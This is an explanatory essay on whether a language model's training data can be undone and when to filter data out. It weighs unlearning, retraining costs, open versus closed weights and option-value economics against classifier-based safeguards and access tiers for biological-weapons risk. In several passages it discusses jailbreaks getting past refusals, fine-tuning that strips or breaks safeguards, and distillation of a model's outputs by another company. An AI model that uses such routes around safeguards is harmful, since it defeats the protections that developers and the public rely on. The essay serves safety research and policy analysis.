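# Whether training on data can be undone, and when to leave data out

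## What happens to data in training, and what can be changed afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that produces text or code after learning from a very large body of existing writing. Its developer chooses this writing, which is mostly web pages but also includes books, scientific papers and source code. The developer or someone else may later wish the model had not been trained on some of it. A virology paper may help someone make biological weapons, a web page may contain a stranger's medical history, and a novel may still be in copyright. Deleting such a document from the stored data after training does not change the model, so the developer has to change the model itself or train another one.

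Developers and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some would leave doubtful data out. Others would include it and control how people use the finished model. Still others are working on training methods that would let a developer remove chosen knowledge later. They disagree partly about facts, chiefly how well current methods can remove knowledge from a model, and partly because the word "irreversible" covers at least four different situations. A developer may be in one of these situations without being in the others.

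### How documents become weights

A model consists of its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training begins with random weights. Software cuts each document into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads the opening tokens of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss. For a passage of T tokens x₁ … x_T and weights θ, the loss is

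L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at nine tenths it adds only 0.11. Calculus supplies the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives for each weight the change in the loss if that weight moved a little, and the program moves all the weights a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch of text, and so on through the whole body. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run (one for a model at the leading edge) at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At one operation a second each, everyone on Earth together would need some 400 million years.

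A single training step usually changes nearly all the weights, using a gradient averaged over many documents, so each document's effect is mixed with the others' from the start and isn't stored in a separate place. The next step starts from the changed weights, so every later gradient would have been slightly different if one document had been absent. To remove that document's effect exactly, a developer would need to know what weights the later steps would have produced without it, and the sure way to find out is to run those steps again.

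A model memorises some of its training data, so when given the opening of a famous speech, it may continue word for word. It also generalises, which means it picks up regularities that run across many documents, such as grammar or the way viruses enter cells, and applies them in sentences that none of those documents contain. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can memorise by training them on random data. Random data has no regularities, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing some of it. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). As the amount of training data increased, models memorised until that capacity was full, then began to generalise and stored less of each item.

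The number of bits a model can store per parameter is unsettled. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels on far smaller networks, the smallest of which stored about 5,000 bits, and finds 0.78 bits per parameter. In both papers, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Even at the higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store very little of its training text word for word. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Such a model could store about 3 gigabytes, while the text takes up roughly two terabytes, so it has less than a twentieth of a bit per token. Morris and colleagues tested models only up to 1.5 billion parameters, so this extrapolates their estimate, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion hardly depends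 on the exact figure. The model cannot keep most documents word for word. It does keep some passages, usually ones that recur often, along with a great deal that it learned from many documents together.

Removing a copied passage from a model is therefore a different task from removing knowledge. The passage is a specific string, so a developer can check whether the model still produces it. Knowledge of how a virus spreads doesn't correspond to any particular string. Thousands of documents contributed to it, and leaving out any one of them would have made almost no difference.

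### Where a developer can act

Before training, a developer can filter the data, using software to check each document or token and drop the unwanted ones. O'Brien and colleagues dropped about 8 per cent of their pretraining documents to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. During training, the developer still controls what data the model is trained on and when. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more in a closing phase, known as annealing or midtraining, that gave extra weight to instructional and specialist material. In one version, they filtered the data for the closing phase more selectively than the data for the main phase. Some experimental methods also direct chosen knowledge into chosen weights during training.

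After pretraining, the developer works on the existing weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model declines a request. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge (the forget set) while keeping the rest (the retain set). Researchers judge the result against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

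Last, developers can control what happens when the model is used. Separate programs called input and output filters can screen what people type and what the model returns without changing the weights. A search tool can also add documents to the prompt that were never in the training data.

### Removal and suppression

A change made after pretraining may remove information from the weights, or may only suppress it, so that the information is still there but the model doesn't show it. The results can look alike from outside. EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering work with the UK AI Security Institute, uses bomb-making as an example in its companion article *Deep Ignorance*. A model with refusal training may decline to explain how to build a bomb, but the instructions are still in its weights, and a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal, can obtain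 them. A model with no such instructions in its weights is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses anything.

Further training distinguishes the cases better than prompting does. The same group took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes forbidden kinds of text. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. When they then fine-tuned the model on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the safeguard broke down. The model can hardly have learned the recovered knowledge from Wikitext, so that knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Models trained without the filtered-out documents gained nothing on the test from the same fine-tuning.

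Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, say that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Such tests can show that knowledge was suppressed, if it returns after unrelated training, but they cannot confirm that it is gone, because the attack may have been too weak to bring it back.

### Closed and open weights

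When a safeguard only suppresses what a model has learned, without removing it, the risk depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor and filter that traffic, replace the model with a corrected one, or shut it off.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, copy and modify. Groups such as EleutherAI release models this way so that outside researchers can study them directly and users can keep their data on their own machines. The developer also loses the last stage of control. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the input and output filters and fine-tune away the refusals, so any protection that remains has to be in the weights when the model is released.

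### Four senses of "irreversible"

In the strictest sense, including data in training is irreversible if no procedure can remove what the model learned from the forget set while preserving what it learned from the retain set, with much less compute than retraining. The condition about the retain set is needed because overwriting every weight with random numbers would remove everything. Such a claim of irreversibility is about methods, so a better method could make it false. It applies to both closed and open-weight models.

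A weaker sense concerns money and time. Retraining without the data always works, in that the new model was never trained on it, but a frontier run is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train and cost $490 million. On 100,000 such chips, that is a little over 100 days. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But these estimates cover only some models, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. A year's growth at that rate would raise Grok 4's cost to about $1.7 billion. A reasonable guess for a frontier run in 2026 is between $500 million and $2 billion.

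Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 40% each year since 2020. It expects runs to reach a limit of around nine months in 2027, beyond which a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Projecting back from that limit at the same growth rate, a run in mid-2026 would last six months or slightly more.

These are large sums, but a leading developer could pay them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A repeat run is also much cheaper than the original development, because the developer has already paid for the experiments that led to the recipe. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending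 in 2024, and 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

So a developer could retrain once to correct a grave mistake, but retraining takes six months, which makes it impractical for every deletion request. The practical course is to leave the documents out of the next model, which the developer planned to train anyway, and keep using the current one until then. This can be a complete remedy within the developer's own service if the model is closed, since the old version goes out of use. It doesn't fix an open-weight model that has already been released, because people can keep using copies they have downloaded.

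Once a model's weights are released, the copies cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, warns that after release there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Even a perfect unlearning method would not fix the old copies unless the people holding them chose to apply it. A closed model does not have this problem unless someone steals its weights.

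A closed developer can withdraw its own model, but by then someone else may have released weights with much the same abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

Including data in training can also be irreversible because other models can inherit its effects. People fine-tune open-weight models, starting from the original weights, and share the results. Closed models can also pass on what they learned, because other developers can train on their outputs, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Withdrawing the Claude version used would not change any model MiniMax had trained on those exchanges. Such a model's inheritance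 presumably depends on what the exchanges were about, so distillation passes on information less completely than copying the weights does.

A model can also be trained on another model's outputs without anyone intending it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence of distillation, because GLM-5 may have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web. If so, one model's outputs can reach the next model's training data through the web.

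A developer who regrets training on some data can therefore undo most of the damage with extra work if the model's weights are closed, but cannot take back what the model has already output. Once the weights have been openly released, the developer can correct only future models.

Leaving data out is easier to reverse than training on it, because the omitted documents still exist and later training can add them. The dispute over doubtful data depends on this difference, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments give a first idea of its size. When the team fine-tuned their filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed, scores on WMDP-Bio rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. On separate questions written from the abstracts of such papers, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but they came close to the unfiltered model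 when the team put the relevant abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI concludes that the provider of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, whereas anyone who has the papers can supply them to a model with open weights.

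## The case for treating inclusion as irreversible

Leaving data out is easier to reverse than including it, so a developer might adopt a precautionary rule of treating the inclusion of potentially harmful data as irreversible. The researchers whose work most supports this rule argue for filtering data before training. They do not state the rule so absolutely, but most of their reasons for filtering also support it.

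### Why some researchers want to act before training

O'Brien and colleagues start by noting that the safeguards developers add to open-weight models after pretraining are weak. They cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, removed these safeguards. Meanwhile, developers of closed models had begun to warn about their own products. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months, so they would be about as capable by the middle of 2026.

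The team therefore filtered the data before training. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list of biology keywords, without checking whether the document was dangerous. The team accepted losing a good deal of harmless biology in order to miss as little dangerous material as possible.

For closed models, they connect data filtering with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Withstanding many kinds of tampering is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability altogether. Its developer can then base the safety case on that inability, rather than on trust that no jailbreak will get past the input and output filters. The team limits these claims to precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, and calls filtering a useful part of risk management.

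Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue more broadly that a capability is "extremely hard to remove" once a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) has it. In their account, pretraining gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately, later stages mostly make those abilities usable, and the model's internal organisation makes it hard to remove one ability without affecting related ones. They have little more faith in the filters that closed developers put around their models, because low-effort jailbreaks get past those too. They expect a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game" between developers who patch gaps and attackers who look for new ones.

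Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from scraps, such as a quoted sentence, in a few of its English training documents. This supports the precautionary case because it means a small amount of text can give a model an ability its developer never intended. It also makes filtering harder, because a program that filters whole documents must either let the scraps through or discard a lot of good text around them. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, and they report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

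Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and is one of O'Brien's co-authors, criticises developers who don't examine their data at all. In Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, she disputes what she says is a favourite story at OpenAI, that training data is "unfathomably large" and so nobody could know what is in it. OpenAI does filter some data, and has said that it screened the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model for hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. A developer who couldn't identify the harmful documents would find a mistake harder to correct, because they could neither assemble a forget set nor retrain without those documents.

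Better unlearning methods could address Rathi and Radford's argument, but not the part of the precautionary case about models that never receive a correction.

### How a mistake spreads to other models

While training a model, developers save copies of its weights at intervals, called checkpoints, mainly to protect the run against crashes. If the doubtful documents came late in training, the developer can also return to the last checkpoint before them and repeat only the rest of the run without those documents. But developers normally shuffle their data, so documents on any large subject appear from the first batches onwards and influence nearly every checkpoint.

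The closing phase of training for the *Deep Ignorance* models used 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, so returning to the checkpoint before it would mean repeating only an eleventh of the training. However, the stronger filter caught 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 per cent in the closing phase. If those documents were of average length, about nine tenths of the suspect text was in the main phase, and an unfiltered model would already have been trained on it by the earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint therefore avoids most of the retraining only if the developer has deliberately held doubtful data until the end.

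Fine-tuning carries the mistake into models that other people make. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it keeps what the parent learned about viruses unless the new training happens to overwrite it, which is unlikely if the new examples are customer-service conversations. The new model's maker may never have seen the original data. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also weaken a safeguard in the parent, as the Wikitext experiment showed, so the new model may be more dangerous than its parent.

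If the original developer publishes a corrected model, the models already fine-tuned from the old one stay as they were. Each owner would have to download the corrected weights and repeat the fine-tuning, and so would anyone who had built on that owner's model. Some will have lost their training examples or abandoned the project, and the developer has no list of the people affected.

Rathi and Radford cite some experimental evidence on distillation from Lee and colleagues (2025), who made one model, the teacher, suppress a capability and then trained another, the student, from scratch on its outputs. The student performed like a model trained only on harmless data. A teacher whose outputs leave out a subject therefore passes little of it on, even if the knowledge is still in its weights. By the same reasoning, a teacher whose outputs cover the subject can pass it to a student even if the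 student's developer filtered it out of the web pages. The developer therefore also has to screen model-written text, which is now common in training data. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology documents and mixed the results into the final phase of some experimental runs.

For open-weight models, then, a mistake becomes harder to correct with every model derived from the original. The difficulty may therefore grow fastest during the months when the developer is waiting to find out whether there was a mistake.

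### What an open choice is worth

Economists studied this kind of decision in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide on a development that would permanently destroy a natural area, such as clear-cutting a redwood forest that could be kept for recreation. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris through public forests. In such cases a planner knows fairly well what the timber or the road is worth, but does not know how much people will value the forest in twenty years.

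An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain amount with its average and picks the option with the larger total. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The averages leave out what the planner may learn later. A planner who learns the forest's value can act on it only if the forest is still standing.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a simplified numerical example of the choice between keeping and clearing a forest. Keeping the forest for two periods is worth 320 if its value turns out high and 60 if it turns out low. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value will keep it if the value is high and clear it if the value is low. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on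 average, the midpoint of 320 and 140. A promise to preserve the forest for ever would be worth only 190, the midpoint of 320 and 60.

Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments the planner could make at the start:

QOV = E(wait) − max[E(develop now), E(preserve for ever)]

Fisher later set out three conditions for a reversible choice to have this extra value, which the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) quotes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible.

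Leaving data out is like leaving the forest standing, because the developer can still include the data later. Releasing the weights of a model trained on that data is like clearing the forest. The comparison is closest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to include a whole collection of virology papers. When a planner chooses how much of the forest to clear, uncertainty does not always favour clearing less. Developers often make a similar choice when they set how suspicious a document must look before the filter drops it, so the theory does not imply that more uncertainty always calls for a stricter filter.

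### A worked illustration

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer who includes some data gains b in each of two periods, which might be successive generations of a model. The data is harmful with probability p, and everyone finds out whether it is at the start of period two. If it is harmful, a developer who included it can leave it in, gaining b but losing H, or remove it, losing R and gaining no b in that period. If it is harmless, a developer who excluded it can add it in period two, gaining b but losing A. Adding it is worthwhile because A is smaller than b.

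| | Data proves harmless (probability 1 − p) | Data proves harmful (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Include at the start | 2b | b − min(R, H − b) |
| Exclude at the start | b − A | 0 |

The term min(R, H − b) appears because a developer with harmful data in the model takes the cheaper way out. Removal costs R, while keeping the data costs H but still earns b. Weighting each row by its probabilities and comparing the totals shows that exclusion wins when

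p × min(R, H − b) > b + (1 − p)A

The left side is the expected loss from having harmful data in the model. The right side is the expected loss from leaving the data out at first, which is one period's benefit plus the expected cost of adding the data later.

Let b = 1, A = 0.5, p = 0.1 and H = 50, which makes the right side 1.45. If removal is possible with R = 5, the left side is 0.5 and the developer should include the data. If removal is impossible, the left side is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 and the developer should exclude it. The data and the chance of harm are the same in both cases. The decision changes from including to excluding when R passes 14.5.

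The same collection of papers may belong in a closed model but not in an open-weight one. Removing it from a closed model later may well be practical, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct the copies already released.

The chance to learn accounts for less of this result than one might expect. When removal is impossible, including the data is worth 2 − 50p and excluding it for good is worth nothing, so exclusion is better above p = 4 per cent even if nobody ever learns anything. The possibility of adding harmless data later lowers the threshold to about 3 per cent, so keeping the choice open changes the decision only when p is between those two figures. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002) that found something similar. Quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary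 valuations right. It can be larger elsewhere. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over three quarters of what respondents would pay.

The illustration favors inclusion in one respect, because the developer discovers the danger in time to remove the data before any harm occurs. If the first sign of trouble is an attack, the developer's mistake results in H, even if removal would have been easy.

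### When waiting teaches nothing

Quasi-option value disappears if delay brings no information. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the same point about decisions in general, arguing that delay is better than acting now only if we expect to decide with better information later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. This is a problem for the precautionary case, because some harms may show up only in trained models. For example, a developer that leaves out virology papers does not learn what a model trained on them could do.

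In the illustration, suppose that developers learn whether the data is harmful only if they include it. If removing it later reduces the payoff by 5, including it is worth 1.4 and excluding it is worth nothing, so the developer should include it and treat the first period as an experiment. If removal is impossible, excluding the data is still the better choice at p = 0.1, but the exclusion becomes permanent. A developer who excludes the data will know no more next year than now and has no reason to expect a different decision then, so "leave it out until we know more" is a misleading description of the policy.

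A developer can study the effect of doubtful data before releasing a model by training two models that differ only in that data and comparing them. O'Brien and colleagues published a family of filtered and unfiltered models so that others could make such comparisons. But the models must be large enough to show a difference. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they could not afford models large enough to show those capabilities. Even on medical exam questions, their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. Frontier developers can afford larger tests, but an informative test may cost nearly as much as the model they are deciding how to train.

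Developers could instead train on everything, test the finished model privately, and release the weights only if it seems safe. This seriously qualifies the precautionary rule, because it moves the irreversible step from training to release. If the model failed the test, they might have to pay for another training run, but they could recover from that loss. However, O'Brien and colleagues admit that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that other attacks would probably extract more. People who download the weights have years to find those attacks.

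Waiting may also help even if nobody learns anything about the data. If unlearning methods improve, R falls, and documents that are too risky to include today may be acceptable in a later model.

### Losses from leaving data out

A model that has read no virology may be less useful to someone designing a vaccine, and a death that the vaccine would have prevented is as permanent as a death in an attack. Sunstein (2003) raised this kind of objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein concluded that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

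In the 2008 essay Sunstein also argues that "irreversible" has several meanings. In one sense any loss of time is irreversible, since an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be spent working instead. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean a large change that would be impossible or very expensive to reverse, while economists mean a cost that nobody can recover. Either of these last two kinds may arise on both sides of a decision, which Sunstein describes as "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels slows a lasting change in the climate, but it also requires spending on new equipment that can't be recovered, and it may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which bring long-lasting dangers.

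Defenders of precaution reply that they never proposed ignoring the risks of the alternatives. *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, from the American think tank Center for Progressive Reform, accepts that choosing between offshore drilling and nuclear power means weighing the risks of both. But it denies that the two sides of every choice carry equal risks.

A gap in training data can at least be filled later. The vaccine designer can put the missing papers in the prompt or wait for a successor model trained on them, whereas papers that were included influence the released weights permanently. A later remedy does not help the patients who die in the meantime, so b has to include their loss. In the illustration with removal impossible, exclusion remains the better choice until b reaches about 4.1, roughly four times the original figure. A developer will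 exclude too much data if it counts only its own revenue in b, and too little if it leaves harm to strangers out of H.

Some people would not accept measuring all these losses on one scale. Sunstein describes a second way of thinking about irreversibility, in which people who mourn an extinct species mean that something unique is gone and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. On that view, a calculation like the one above can inform the decision but not settle it.

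### Small chances of very large harm

When removal is impossible, a large enough H justifies exclusion for almost any p, however small. If H rises from 50 to a million while b and A stay the same, exclusion is the better choice once p exceeds about 1.5 in a million. Nobody can estimate such a small probability for a batch of documents. A chemistry textbook might help someone begin to make a nerve agent, and a history of the First World War might give someone the idea. A developer who excluded data because of every such possibility would have little left to train on. It would also be ignoring the equally tiny chance that the textbook helps someone prevent a disaster of the same size.

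Even a small probability of harm can matter, though. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes. The 2008 essay adds that permanence alone does not justify such precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't call for them.

Precaution is easier to defend if H includes only the harm that the documents would add. One chemistry textbook adds almost none, because thousands of other documents contain the same facts. To keep those facts out of the model, the developer would have to exclude most of chemistry, and b would then be enormous. Precaution works best on narrow collections, such as documents describing methods for making a virus more transmissible. Few such documents exist, few users need them, and specialists can explain what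 someone might do with them, so p is more than a guess.

Keeping data filters narrow takes effort. O'Brien and colleagues built a keyword list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and it flagged about a twelfth of their pretraining data. In the final phase of training, filtering by keyword alone removed 9.4 per cent of the data. Adding a second program that judged each flagged document by its content lowered that to 5.0 per cent.

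The harm that a release adds also depends on which models are already available. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution as giving something up to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. But leaving the virology papers out of a new model does little to preserve the status quo if people can already download a model of similar ability that was trained on them. The precautionary argument therefore applies most strongly to whoever is about to release the most capable open-weight model, since a stronger model may do things with the same papers that earlier ones could not. It is weaker for a closed developer that can screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, because effective screening lowers H while most users keep the benefit b.

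## The case for including the data and guarding its use

Anthropic screens requests in this way, and it has also looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, explained on X why the company judged filtering a poor fit. Wei granted that filtering is attractive because the developer of a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge doesn't have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to such weapons, its models lost relatively little of their ability in those fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved these results, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and it wasn't clear that the lower risk would be worth the loss to science.

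Wei also expected data filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, which it can update when a new jailbreak appears. Wei's conclusion applies to knowledge with many good uses, and Wei would not rule out filtering data on subjects that have few.

### How much a light filter achieves

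Wei gave no figures. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment at the same company, whose results supported filtering. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed that result but added that it is hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results" (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026).

O'Brien doesn't identify the negative results, but one published experiment fits. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. Besides filtering out hazardous biology, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. It had not made this cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests, so the team expected o4-mini to do better on biology.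 They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what the models had learned, and found that the two did about equally well. The team concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is only weak evidence against filtering as O'Brien's team practised it. The two OpenAI models were not a matched pair, and may have differed in ways that hid an effect. Also, when a dataset is halved, a fact that appeared in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred. The *Deep Ignorance* filter dropped every document it flagged, and scores on WMDP-Bio fell almost to chance. The OpenAI result does agree with Wei's observation that a light filter changes little. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by restoring the missing biology, but they didn't try restoring it, and they list doing so among the ways someone might make the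 model more dangerous.

### Separating dangerous knowledge from science

The problem with heavier filtering is that the same facts serve good and bad purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. A filter either keeps or removes a paper on the venom for everyone who uses the model. A classifier judges each request, so it can allow a student's question about how the drug works and block a request for help producing the toxin. It can still make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

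A capable model might also infer some of what its developer left out. One reader of O'Brien's posts suggested asking a filtered model for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second, without mentioning a bomb. To prevent an answer, the developer would have to remove most of physics and chemistry or weaken the model's reasoning. The reader admitted in 2025 that language models had so far been bad at such reconstruction. By August 2026, Anthropic had judged that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

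### Search tools and the redundancy argument

A model often doesn't need to reconstruct missing knowledge, because it can look it up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, and a model with web access can find abstracts itself. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from ending its refusals and from web browsing.

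Tools can supply skills as well as facts. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that two Claude models designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and succeeded for 14 of 15. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that Claude did this by running open-source protein-design programs, with up to $10,000 of computing per target. Claude had learned a good deal of biology in training, so the result doesn't show how well a filtered model would use the same programs.

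O'Brien answered the point about search in 2025. A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* argued that attackers who can search the web can read the results themselves, so the model adds little. In autumn 2026 O'Brien withdrew this argument, calling it a mistake from a time when people mostly used models as chatbots. O'Brien can write code without help, but still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. An attacker might gain in the same way from a model that plans and troubleshoots, even if every fact came from a search engine.

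These points lead to an argument that filtering is redundant. Suppose a developer could filter perfectly, leaving no dangerous knowledge in the weights and losing nothing useful. A model with search tools could still retrieve the dangerous knowledge and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer would need to train the model not to help, or monitor how it is used. But if those measures work for knowledge the model retrieves, they should also work for knowledge it learned in training, which would make the filter unnecessary.

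The argument is persuasive if the safeguards on use are very reliable. If a fraction m of dangerous attempts gets past them, and filtering would defeat a fraction f of those, then filtering prevents m × f of all attempts. For example, if the safeguards miss one attempt in a hundred, and filtering defeats only one in ten of those because good search tools can supply the missing information, then filtering prevents one attempt in a thousand, a small benefit for a large loss of useful biology.

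But m varies. When someone publishes a working jailbreak, m may be close to one until the developer fixes the classifier, and during that time filtering would prevent a tenth of attempts. An attacker whose model has to look everything up also sends search queries and downloads papers, which gives the developer more chances to notice. So filtering could still help as a second line of defence. How much it helps depends mainly on f, which nobody has measured for a frontier model with good tools.

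### One model with several levels of access

Besides refusal training and classifiers, a developer can use access tiers, which set different rules for different users. For example, it can apply strict classifiers to anonymous users and looser ones to scientists whose identity and employer it has checked.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. The system passes blocked questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less helpful to an attacker. This annoyed many people with harmless questions, but Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With advice from outside experts, its staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, used the new rules to make training examples, and retrained the classifier. The new version replaced the old one in August 2026, and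 in Anthropic's tests it sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to Opus 5. If Anthropic had instead removed the biology from the training data, it would have had to train Fable 5 further to loosen the restriction by the same amount.

Anthropic introduced access tiers with the next version. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers still send requests about life science research to a weaker model. Mythos answers more of these requests, and only vetted organisations and individuals can use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its successor is also open only to vetted life scientists and people who defend computer systems.

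The approach also has drawbacks. A biologist outside the access programme gets the weaker model, much as if the developer had filtered the data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may get past the safeguards, and that they are difficult to make robust without blocking harmless requests. They also need continual work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. On this view, the quality of the classifiers matters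 more than the contents of the training data.

### What biological data may be worth

A developer that guards against misuse can include data that a cautious filter would drop, and Anthropic seems to have done so on a large scale. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so a language model can learn from protein sequences as it does from sentences, by predicting what comes next. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested 22 language models for signs of training on these sequences.

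Tu chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), all from families with unknown functions and at most three papers each. Well-known proteins would have been a poor test because their sequences appear in many papers. Tu gave each model the beginning of a protein to continue, then repeated the test on a shuffled copy with the same letters in random order. A model that has learned how real proteins are arranged should do better on the original.

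Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54 per cent of the time for real proteins and 9 per cent for shuffled ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of 27 points. The gap was under 3 points for every OpenAI and Google model tested and for all seven open-weight models. Tu also ran open models built specifically for proteins, and Fable 5.2 beat all of them. The best of these had a gap of 32.5 points.

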